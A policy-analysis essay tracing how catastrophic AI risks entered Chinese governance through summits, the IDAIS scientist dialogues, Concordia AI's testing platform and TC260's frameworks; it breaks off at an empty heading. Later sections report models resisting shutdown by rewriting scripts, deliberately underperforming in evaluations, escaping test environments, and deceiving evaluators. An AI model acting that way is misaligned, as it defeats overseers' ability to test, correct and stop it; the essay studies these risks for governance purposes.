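The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs came out at the World AI Conference on 26 July. One of its thirteen points is about AI safety and calls on countries to "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI", explore "categorized and tiered management approaches" and prepare emergency responses. Another calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as health care and transport. The plan is even vaguer about catastrophe than the Initiative, since it omits terrorists' misuse of AI and the requirement of human control.

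The plan makes a more specific proposal under help for developing countries, where it suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". If two countries recognise each other's assessments, a model that has passed in one needn't repeat the process in the other. That would help Chinese companies that want to sell abroad and give Beijing a reason to make its assessments credible to foreigners. Mutual recognition wouldn't necessarily lead to frontier risk testing, because governments can recognise each other's content-safety tests just as easily.

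The proposal did reach a Chinese standards body. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, called for work on international recognition of evaluation results at the group's first meeting on 31 March 2026, according to Concordia AI. Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included AI agents, services that imitate humans, data security and ways of grading companies' AI security, but not mutual recognition or tests for dangerous capabilities. Zhou also leads one of CnAISDA's member institutions, so he may have brought the idea from there rather than from the Action Plan.

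The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China proposed in 2025 and founded in July 2026, could eventually provide a forum for mutual recognition, though most of the attention it has received concerns its other roles. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference, sees it as a bid to compete with the United States on global governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI, and doesn't mention a testing role. At the same conference, Chinese ministries published a cooperation plan that includes better data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

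### Xi's warning about loss of control

Xi's speech at the conference on 17 July 2026 mattered more for frontier risk testing. Much of it covered familiar ground, including his complaint that other countries overstretch national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). But Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's forum that it was the first time he is known to have referred to loss of control over AI specifically. He also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks", which she takes as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

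Specialists disagree about what Xi's speech will lead to. Schaefer notes that Xi called for new laws, systems to monitor technical risks and emergency response mechanisms. She expects more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu points out that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, whereas Xi gave it prominence, but she still finds China's requirements for the underlying models modest. Arcesati is unsure what Xi meant, partly because of an essay that the party's main theoretical journal published the day before the speech. The essay seemed to give "human control" a wider meaning that included preserving human judgment.

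The speech fits the diplomacy account less well than it first appears. Xi had already spoken of loss of control in January, during a discussion of future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The official summary of an earlier Politburo session, in April 2025, called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The leadership had therefore discussed these ideas at home before Xi presented them to foreigners in Shanghai.

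Public statements like these can still change behaviour. Samm Sacks, who attended the conference, observes that companies look to such speeches for guidance and may benefit from following it. By 10 September, Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks. The regulator may have been following Xi's lead, or responding to the same advances in AI as he was.

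### Talks with Washington

The talks with the United States fit poorly with the claim that Beijing sought out international discussion of catastrophic risk. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's discussion that the Biden administration had to push to get AI safety on the agenda. Beijing was unhappy about American export controls and at first gave the Americans "a cold shoulder". He says it changed its mind when it realised that the world expected leadership from the two most powerful countries and that it would give up little by agreeing to talk. The concern for reputation fits the diplomacy account, but a government that agrees to talks because it gives up little has only a weak reason to change anything at home.

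The result was a single round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society says the channel collapsed after the change of American president mainly because it was staffed by generalists and lacked institutions with both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was about military command and did not require anyone to test a commercial model.

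Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Beijing listed the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Just before the summit, however, Matt Sheehan thought the American side was the one pushing for dialogue. The cyber capabilities of Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed officials in Washington.

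Sheehan wanted the two governments to set up working-level talks on how to test for safety risks, because he thought Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of their American rivals'. He partly blamed the state's other demands, since companies with heavy compliance duties don't add voluntary tests. If he is right, the filing system took up effort that might have gone into frontier risk testing.

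Asia Society suggests the talks could change this. The United States has a government centre that evaluates models, so American negotiators will look for a Chinese equivalent, and Beijing may have to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA's members. Diplomacy would again shape China's institutions, as it did before Paris, but taking part would now require technical expertise and authority.

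In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues expected the two presidents to meet again on 24 September. Axios reported that the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents after that summit. An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model before release.

### From declarations to duties

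None of these international texts created a duty in China to test for catastrophic risks. The clearest stated link between them and a domestic document is TC260's claim that its non-binding frameworks carry out the Initiative. The draft of the filing system's underlying standard that left out TC260's one sentence on catastrophic risks was published in the same week of May 2024 as the Geneva talks. This timing suggests that diplomatic commitments were not shaping the rules that companies must follow.

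CAICT's record after it joined CnAISDA also offers little support for the diplomacy account. CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024, before CnAISDA existed. In 2025, CnAISDA's first year, the results CAICT published narrowed to hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026, CAICT expanded the benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Concordia AI welcomed the change but noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new areas. Representing China abroad may have contributed to the expansion, but any effect took a year to become visible.

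The timing of Chinese announcements around summits is weaker evidence of diplomatic influence than it appears. China's national cyber emergency response team announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative on 18 May 2026, three days after Trump left Beijing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative*. The CAC and other agencies were guiding the initiative, and they are unlikely to have organised it in three days. Alarm about Mythos is a simpler explanation. TC260 issued Framework 3.0 ten days before the expected date of the September summit, but it had also issued both earlier versions in September.

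Diplomacy may also work more quietly through the World Internet Conference, an international body with close ties to the CAC. In a report that Concordia AI describes, the conference proposed shared evaluation tools and testing platforms, cross-border early warning, and emergency rules for halting the deployment of dangerous models. It also proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related fields. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC's views. Unlike the Foreign Ministry, the CAC could turn such proposals into conditions for launching a product.

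Diplomacy may better explain which risks Chinese documents name than why anyone tests for them. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan suggested that Beijing has been more sceptical than Washington about AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks because it worries less about foreign terrorists, though he called the idea "half-baked". If Sheehan is right, Chinese officials had little domestic reason to name these weapons, which makes it more plausible that foreign influence led them to do so. Gewirtz disagreed. He thinks the party plans obsessively for the worst case but had assumed that AI added little to existing means of attack. If Gewirtz is right, Beijing needed evidence that models had become more dangerous, which could come from a test but not from a summit declaration.

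## The case for contact with the international safety community

Testers need to know which abilities to look for and how much of each is too much, while a summit declaration can warn of catastrophe in general terms. According to the safety-community account, Chinese institutions learned these specifics from scientists and organisations in regular contact with foreign researchers. The best-documented contact is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced a written list of dangers in March 2024. If that list shaped Chinese practice, later Chinese documents should contain traces of it.

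The timing is consistent with contact having had an influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it was long unclear whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western researchers' concern about extreme risks, but Chinese discussion of the subject changed significantly in the two years to August 2024. The first two dialogues took place in those years, but ChatGPT was also released then, which gave people everywhere a reason to reconsider the risks.

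### The dialogues

Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua convened the first dialogue in October 2023 with the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI was a partner, and its *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the joint statement in English and Chinese. The signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of BAAI.

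Companies joined the following March in Beijing, where the signatories included Zhipu chief executive Zhang Peng, ByteDance head of research Li Hang and two more leaders of BAAI, according to the non-profit FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice in September 2024. The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025.

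The Shanghai signatories were the closest to the people who run tests and write commitments. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute and chairs the general working group of AIIA, the body behind the December 2024 commitments. It also lists his CAICT colleague Hu Naying, who chairs a safety governance group at AIIA, Pan Xudong of Fudan University, and a co-founder of StepFun.

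The four statements became more specific about testing over time, at least until Venice:

| Statement | Asked of developers | Asked of governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Show regulators, during training and before deployment, that the most advanced models will not cross red lines; share risk assessments | Register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies; require independent audits |
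| Beijing, March 2024 | Demonstrate that models will not cross red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs | Register models and training runs above a threshold; make access to world markets depend on an international audit of domestic rules |
| Venice, September 2024 | Test all models to some extent; submit a safety case for those above an early-warning threshold; monitor them after release | Make regular testing for dangerous capabilities compulsory, with independent audits before deployment; recognise one another's frameworks |
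| Shanghai, July 2025 | Carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing; monitor models before and after release | Make those duties compulsory; agree on red lines that others can verify; support an international body for standards |

The Venice proposal is the most practical. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) suggests light testing for models below an early-warning threshold, a level of ability that indicates a red line may be near. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would need a safety case, an analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Most models would therefore need little testing, and only a few would need a safety case. The signatories also warned that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so they wanted developers of the most capable systems to do more than pass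 a test.

Some of these demands resemble later proposals from Chinese institutions. The Venice statement called for mutual recognition of safety frameworks ten months before China's Global AI Governance Action Plan proposed mutual recognition of assessments. But mutual recognition is a standard device in trade policy, so Chinese officials would not have needed scientists to suggest it.

### The Beijing red lines

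The Ditchley statement asked for red lines without saying what they should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, names five:

- **Autonomous Replication or Improvement.** A system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
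- **Power Seeking.** A system must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting Weapon Development.** Systems must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", and they must not breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
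- **Deception.** A system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

A dangerous capability evaluation could test for replication, cyberattack and help with weapons, but power seeking is a tendency rather than an ability. Deception is on the list because a model that can hide its abilities could pass all the other tests.

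The list sets no numerical thresholds, so a tester would have to decide what "substantially" or "unduly" means. The scientists acknowledged this by calling for methods to turn the red lines into working tests before any model came close to crossing one.

### Where the red lines went

In the table below, "same idea" means that a later document names the same danger in its own words. No later document repeats a whole item verbatim, though some share a word or two.

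| Beijing red line | TC260's first framework (September 2024) | December 2024 commitments | Shanghai AI Laboratory framework (July 2025) | Other possible sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replication or improvement | Same idea for copying; improvement absent | Absent | Same idea, split between self-replication and uncontrolled AI research | TC260-003 (February 2024) |
| Power seeking | Same idea, close wording | Absent | Absent as a separate item | Published research abroad |
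| Help with weapons | Same idea | Absent | Same idea for biological and chemical weapons; nuclear absent | TC260-003; arms-control policy |
| Cyberattacks | Same idea | Absent | Same idea | TC260-003; Bletchley Declaration |
| Deception | Absent | Absent | Same idea, but broader; shares the word "deception" | TC260-003 |

The wording of the December 2024 commitments doesn't support this account. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes them as covering safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, model transparency and research on frontier safety. A company could do all of that without testing for any of the five red lines. The revised version of July 2025 adds a commitment to assess the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", but it doesn't define the frontier risks it refers to.

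The evidence from TC260 is better. Its first framework warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Most of the items the scientists listed in Beijing had already appeared in TC260-003, the filing system's technical document. Power seeking had not, and it appeared in the framework six months after the Beijing list.

That is suggestive, but the drafters could have found the idea elsewhere. The framework's references to outside resources and self-awareness have no counterpart in the Beijing list. OpenAI had already published results in March 2023 from a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. That combination is closer to TC260's wording than anything in the IDAIS statement.

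The Ditchley dialogue took place early enough that it could also have prompted the sentence on long-term risks in TC260-003. But the Ditchley statement doesn't mention self-replication or AI that deceives people, so the drafters probably got those ideas by reading published research.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which Concordia AI co-wrote, includes close equivalents of four of the Beijing statement's five red lines. It also covers persuasion and manipulation, and collusion between AI systems. Neither is on the Beijing list, so the statement can't have been the framework's only source.

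### The idea of an early warning

The early-warning level is easier to trace than the red lines. Brian Tse, founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, put the idea to ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to Concordia AI's transcript, he cited the five Beijing red lines and called for continuous testing for "early warning indicators" that a model was approaching one. He also proposed agreed responses when a model crosses a threshold, such as more safety research and human oversight until the developer can show the model is safe.

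In Shanghai in July 2024, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggested having yellow lines, or warning lines, alongside red lines. The Venice statement, which included early-warning thresholds, followed in September. Yao and Zeng Yi, who both signed it, were leading figures in CnAISDA. In Paris five months later, CnAISDA's English-language paper also proposed "early warning thresholds". The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 defined yellow lines as early-warning indicators.

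This is stronger evidence than the red-line table because the phrase is more specific and the same people keep appearing. Concordia AI proposed early-warning indicators in Seoul and then co-wrote a Chinese framework built on them. But the evidence doesn't show that the idea spread only from West to East, since Zhou spoke of yellow lines two months before the Venice meeting and Tse runs a Beijing organisation. Western companies' safety policies also already used early-warning levels, and the Venice statement cites those policies as something to build on.

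### Concordia AI as a go-between

Little is public about how Concordia AI pays for its work. Tse describes it as a social enterprise, but that doesn't identify its sources of income. Its funding matters for the safety-community account because foreign grants would make Concordia AI look more like a channel for foreign priorities, while fees from Chinese clients would suggest domestic demand. The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

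Britain invited Concordia AI's Tse to the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Concordia AI was also one of ten academic and civil society organisations at the Seoul summit. One of its managers, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an assessment by a large group of experts that the summits used as common ground. Its staff also contributed to a Peking University-led paper on AI deception. It explains Chinese documents to English-language readers in its newsletter and publishes accounts of its events in Chinese on WeChat.

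Its forum at the World AI Conference on 5 July 2024 is the clearest recorded case of foreign and Chinese testers discussing methods. Concordia AI (2024) reports that Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading Western AI developers, described different kinds of evaluation and recommended five practices. These included testing how a model behaves under deliberate attack as well as in normal use, and measuring marginal risk, meaning how much more a model helps a would-be attacker than a web search would.

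Wei Kai of CAICT then presented its AI Safety Benchmark, including the part meant to assess red lines in the development and use of AI. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described the laboratory's evaluations and its role in drafting a Chinese standard for assessing generative AI. He called for more rigorous methods because he thought researchers still understood the risks of large models poorly. Qiao and Meserole both wanted international cooperation, and Meserole said testers needed shared definitions of terms such as "red-teaming".

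Five months later Wei's industry alliance announced the December 2024 commitments, which include safety testing. The forum could have influenced the commitments, but Chinese institutions were already testing models before it took place. In Seoul, Tse had pointed to evaluations by CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI on threats such as cybersecurity and users' attempts to get round safeguards, and to academic work on dangerous uses of AI in chemistry and biology. The forum could have helped these institutions test better, or test for different things.

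### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI began testing models itself with the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes the platform as China's first focused on catastrophic risks and announces its first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia AI argued that developers' own assessments are not standardised and that one-off outside tests don't show whether risks are rising or falling.

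The platform uses benchmark questions and tasks to measure what a model can do in each area and how safely it behaves, then combines the two into a Risk Index. If a new model is better at finding flaws in software but refuses no more requests for attacks than the previous one did, its index goes up. Combining the scores makes it possible to compare many models over time, but a capable model with good safeguards can have the same index as a weaker model with poor safeguards. The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

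On 29 May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of 2026, but that safety related to loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July, and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that increase may come from changes in the tests rather than the models, since it coincided with the new version.

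The platform is good evidence for the safety-community account because an organisation with close foreign ties ran the tests itself. It also covers the subjects that Chinese evaluators usually leave to others. In a November 2025 report that Concordia AI summarises, CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper covered the platform, so it has reached people in China beyond specialists. But Concordia AI cannot stop the release of a model that scores badly.

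### Concerns the participants already had

One objection is that these scientists were senior figures who had come to worry about AI for their own reasons, so nobody had to persuade them. Yao and Zhang Yaqin helped convene the dialogues, so it would be odd to say they got the idea from abroad. Zeng Yi makes his own case for red lines in a paper from his Beijing centre, in which he, Guan and colleagues examine different concepts of existential risk and argue for limits on both AI systems and the people who build them.

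Chinese officials also spoke of losing control before IDAIS existed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". He called for evaluation throughout an AI system's life and wanted humans to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

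The party leadership also has advisers outside this circle. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and in July he warned that self-improving AI could escape human control. His name is not on any of the first four IDAIS statements. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety, so the public record doesn't show where he got the idea.

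The objection is right about the worry, but it doesn't refute the account. Zhang Jun's speech doesn't list abilities to test for, so a tester could not have worked from it. The dialogues turned a general fear into specific items and procedures. The first two statements also show how such proposals can spread. Both asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. At the July 2024 forum, Ji Weidong, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had signed neither statement, supported the same proportion. Zhang Yaqin, who had signed both, suggested only 10% at the same event.

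In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of CnAISDA. They call the network's creation a significant victory for Chinese policy entrepreneurs who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and an example of how AI safety ideas that began internationally can spread across political systems. On this reading, the Chinese scientists had concerns of their own, and contact with foreign colleagues gave them arguments and proposals they could use at home.

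### Statements that bind nobody

The other objection is that a scientist's signature creates no duty for anyone, which is formally true. China has not adopted the most demanding proposals. Its filing system still depends on a service's audience rather than the model's abilities, and it doesn't require developers to register open-weight copies, although the Ditchley statement recommended this.

The organisers tried to address this by taking the statements to people with power. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says that on the second day in Beijing the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, and that officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is an organiser's description of a polite meeting, and it doesn't name the officials or mention any promises. Around the 2025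 conference Geoffrey Hinton, who had just attended the Shanghai dialogue, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings don't reveal which risks were discussed.

Company signatures are slightly better evidence of a link. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May. He may have led Zhipu to sign, but a chief executive already interested in foreign recognition would have had good reason to sign both. Contact has since spread to employees of larger firms. Casper and Mindermann's Singapore report also lists people from Huawei and Ant Group.

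CAICT fits this account less well. In July 2025, Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement, which says that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Four months later, CAICT's own report gave loss of control from highly advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term. In February 2026, CAICT added loss of control and deception to its benchmark. Wei and Hu may have argued for the addition, but their signing the statement clearly did not determine CAICT's priorities.

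The fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, focused on a subject on which governments needed less persuading. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a call for states to cooperate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and to build strong evaluation capacity. The signatories warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They mentioned loss of control as a later danger and said the attacks already under way should serve as a warning of it.

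## How catastrophic risks entered TC260's frameworks and standards

Like the scientists' statements, TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks are not binding. But TC260 also writes the standards behind the filing system, so companies could later have to test for a risk that appears in a framework. TC260 has issued a new version of the framework every September since 2024 and has treated loss of control more seriously each time, but its standards have changed much less.

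### Version 1.0: four risks and no tests for them

At the end of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a table matches every risk with technical countermeasures. These are the pairings for the four risks closest to frontier risk testing:

| Risk | What TC260 warned of | Technical countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons knowledge | AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Limit services to their intended use, remove features that people might abuse, and trace what AI systems end up being used for |
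| Cyber misuse | AI could automate attacks by finding software flaws, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails | Protect the model from interference and tampering while it runs |
| Loss of control | AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans | Emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure, and public safety and health |
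| Reuse of foundation models | Flaws in a foundation model could pass to the models that others build on it | Protect the model from tampering, and stop it from unlawfully revealing personal information and important data |

None of these countermeasures is a test, and some barely address the risk. Protecting a model from tampering stops attackers from sabotaging it but doesn't stop a criminal from using it to write malicious code. Whether the emergency controls apply depends on where people use an AI system, so they would cover a modest chatbot in a ministry but not a far more capable model in a developer's laboratory.

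TC260 didn't yet treat open weights as a danger in themselves. It worried about inherited flaws, but it also recommended releasing AI technology under open-source terms to make China's supply chain more secure.

In its general guidelines, TC260 advised developers to run safety evaluations regularly, define the objectives and scope beforehand, use simulated environments and write detailed reports. It didn't say which dangers the evaluations should cover, so a developer could follow all of this advice while testing only for bias.

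TC260 also wanted China to create a testing system based on risk levels and to register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". It gave no number for the threshold. Registering systems by capacity would have differed significantly from filing, which depends on a service's audience. TC260 may have borrowed the idea from the IDAIS scientists, who had asked for something similar at Ditchley in October 2023, but it could equally have come from the European Union's AI Act, which also uses a computing threshold.

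### Version 2.0: weapons knowledge and open models

Sheehan and Singer find that version 2.0, from September 2025, expanded most on its predecessor in its treatment of open-source models, jobs and other social effects, and catastrophic risks. They don't list cyberattacks among the areas that changed most.

Version 2.0 changed less on weapons than it appears to. Version 1.0 had already covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In version 2.0, TC260 added a warning that extremists might obtain knowledge of these weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. The countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote, keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of the training material, was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words. It fits the new warning badly, because a model can look up a document it wasn't trained on.

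A dangerous capability evaluation would show whether the filtering had worked. Testers could give the filtered model its usual search tools and measure how much more it helped a novice than a search engine would. TC260 recommended the filtering but did not ask for this kind of evaluation.

TC260 now addressed open models, in what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. It warned that defects in an open model could spread to everything built on it, and that open foundation models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It recommended stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from these models.

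The assessment in this countermeasure doesn't address the second risk, because a criminal who retrains a model to help with attacks isn't exploiting an inherited flaw. The relevant test would be to retrain the model before release, as a criminal might, and then measure what it can do. Sheehan and Singer also find the countermeasure unsatisfying, though they consider the acknowledgment of the risk significant.

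Loss of control also became more prominent. In version 1.0, TC260 had said in Chinese only that a future loss of control "could not be ruled out", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In version 2.0, it described how an AI system might make a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 also added a governance principle on preventing loss of control. According to a later expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

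The countermeasures for loss of control included "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and a new appendix recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. An off switch is useful only if the system lets people use it, and testers could check whether it does. The closest thing Sheehan and Singer find to a request for such testing is a general call for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". They note that the science of measuring these risks was still immature, in China and elsewhere.

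### Grading an invented system

Version 2.0 also introduced risk grades based on three factors: how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. TC260 kept these factors in version 3.0. There are five grades, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary that describes them as new in version 3.0.

Suppose a company sells biology laboratories an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The agent plans experiments, orders the materials and can work for days without supervision, so a regulator gives it 4 out of 5 for intelligence. It gets 5 for application because some of the customers handle dangerous pathogens, and 1 for scale because only 40 laboratories use it.

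The overall grade depends on how the regulator combines these invented scores. The agent is at level 5 if the highest score counts, but at level 3 if the regulator takes the average, 3.3, because the low score for its small customer base offsets the high score for its sensitive use. The highest score is the better guide for a catastrophic risk, since one laboratory could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer describe TC260's system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and its drafters expected each sector's regulators to adapt it.

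None of the three scores shows whether the agent can help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A dangerous capability evaluation could inform the score for intelligence, but a regulator could also assign that score from a product description. The other two factors are hard to apply before launch, when frontier risk testing matters most, because the model has no users yet and perhaps no settled purpose. They are also hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't know who will download them or why.

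### Version 3.0: agents and models that deceive their testers

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, after a year in which AI agents had become much more capable. In the preface, TC260 describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also warns that models are starting to improve themselves, and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast or in which direction the technology develops. Version 1.0 did not mention self-improvement.

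TC260 also widened the range of harms it considered serious enough for prompt action. In version 1.0 these were threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In version 3.0 it added threats to human survival and development, and called for research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

Loss of control also moved within the framework. Version 1.0 listed it last among the risks, as an ethical problem for the future. Version 3.0 still includes escape from human control in a category for long-term effects, but some of the warning signs now appear near the start, among the flaws of present-day models. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions.

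In a separate box, TC260 gives three examples:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited weaknesses in their test environment to break out and enter real outside systems, because this would raise their scores.

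The second example matters most for frontier risk testing. A low score on a dangerous capability evaluation does not show that a model is harmless if the model can deliberately fail. TC260 lists the effectiveness of safety evaluations among the things such behaviour calls into question. Version 1.0 did not mention models that deceive people.

TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports and names no models, companies or tests. The break-outs resemble two events from the summer of 2026 that The Straits Times describes. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment. If TC260 had these events in mind, it added the risk because tests had already gone wrong in public, and it could have read about them without attending a dialogue or a summit.

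TC260 now separates three problems with cyberattacks. People with little skill can launch complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may stop working. An agent with a legitimate task may also attack another system to complete it, with no criminal involved. The countermeasure in version 1.0, protecting the model from tampering, does not address this third problem.

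TC260 doesn't take sides on open weights. It acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers can't fix every copy, but it complains that outsiders can't properly inspect the safeguards of closed models. Chinese developers have an interest in that comparison, though the point about closed models has some merit. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it had used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful.

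The most detailed measures concern agents. According to OhmyNews, an appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, getting human approval for high-risk actions, and withdrawing its credentials when it goes out of service. OhmyNews compares this to how a company manages its staff.

A good argument for this approach is that limiting an agent's access reduces the damage it can do, even if its developer misjudged its abilities or the agent hid them during testing. But TC260's examples include models that took permissions nobody had given them, so someone still has to test whether the most capable models can get past the limits.

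Officials from two of the bodies that helped draft version 3.0 have described the testing they have in mind. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster CCTV that tests should change as the technology does, and that companies' self-assessments should be combined with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Filing already works in much the same way. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. These gaps are real, but tests that filled them would not show whether a model can help build a weapon.

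### What the CAC said in 2026

CAC officials have also started to talk about these risks in public. On 1 September 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 came out, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong urged particular vigilance against frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Her warning closely resembles the third example in TC260's box. Since the CAC guides TC260's work on the frameworks, the two statements probably come from the same discussions and shouldn't count as independent signs of concern.

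Concordia AI had reported by 10 September that the regulator had also flagged AI-enabled biological risks. This is more surprising, because biological weapons had been in TC260's frameworks since 2024 without becoming part of the filing test. There had been loss-of-control incidents that summer, but no comparable public event involving biology. The CAC may have been working through a list of risks it already had, or it may have seen evidence that it didn't publish.

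The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, raised a different concern on 13 September, writing that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. A government afraid of foreign models has a strong reason to strengthen its networks and build capable models of its own, but less reason to hold back a Chinese developer whose model is good at hacking.

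### From framework to standard

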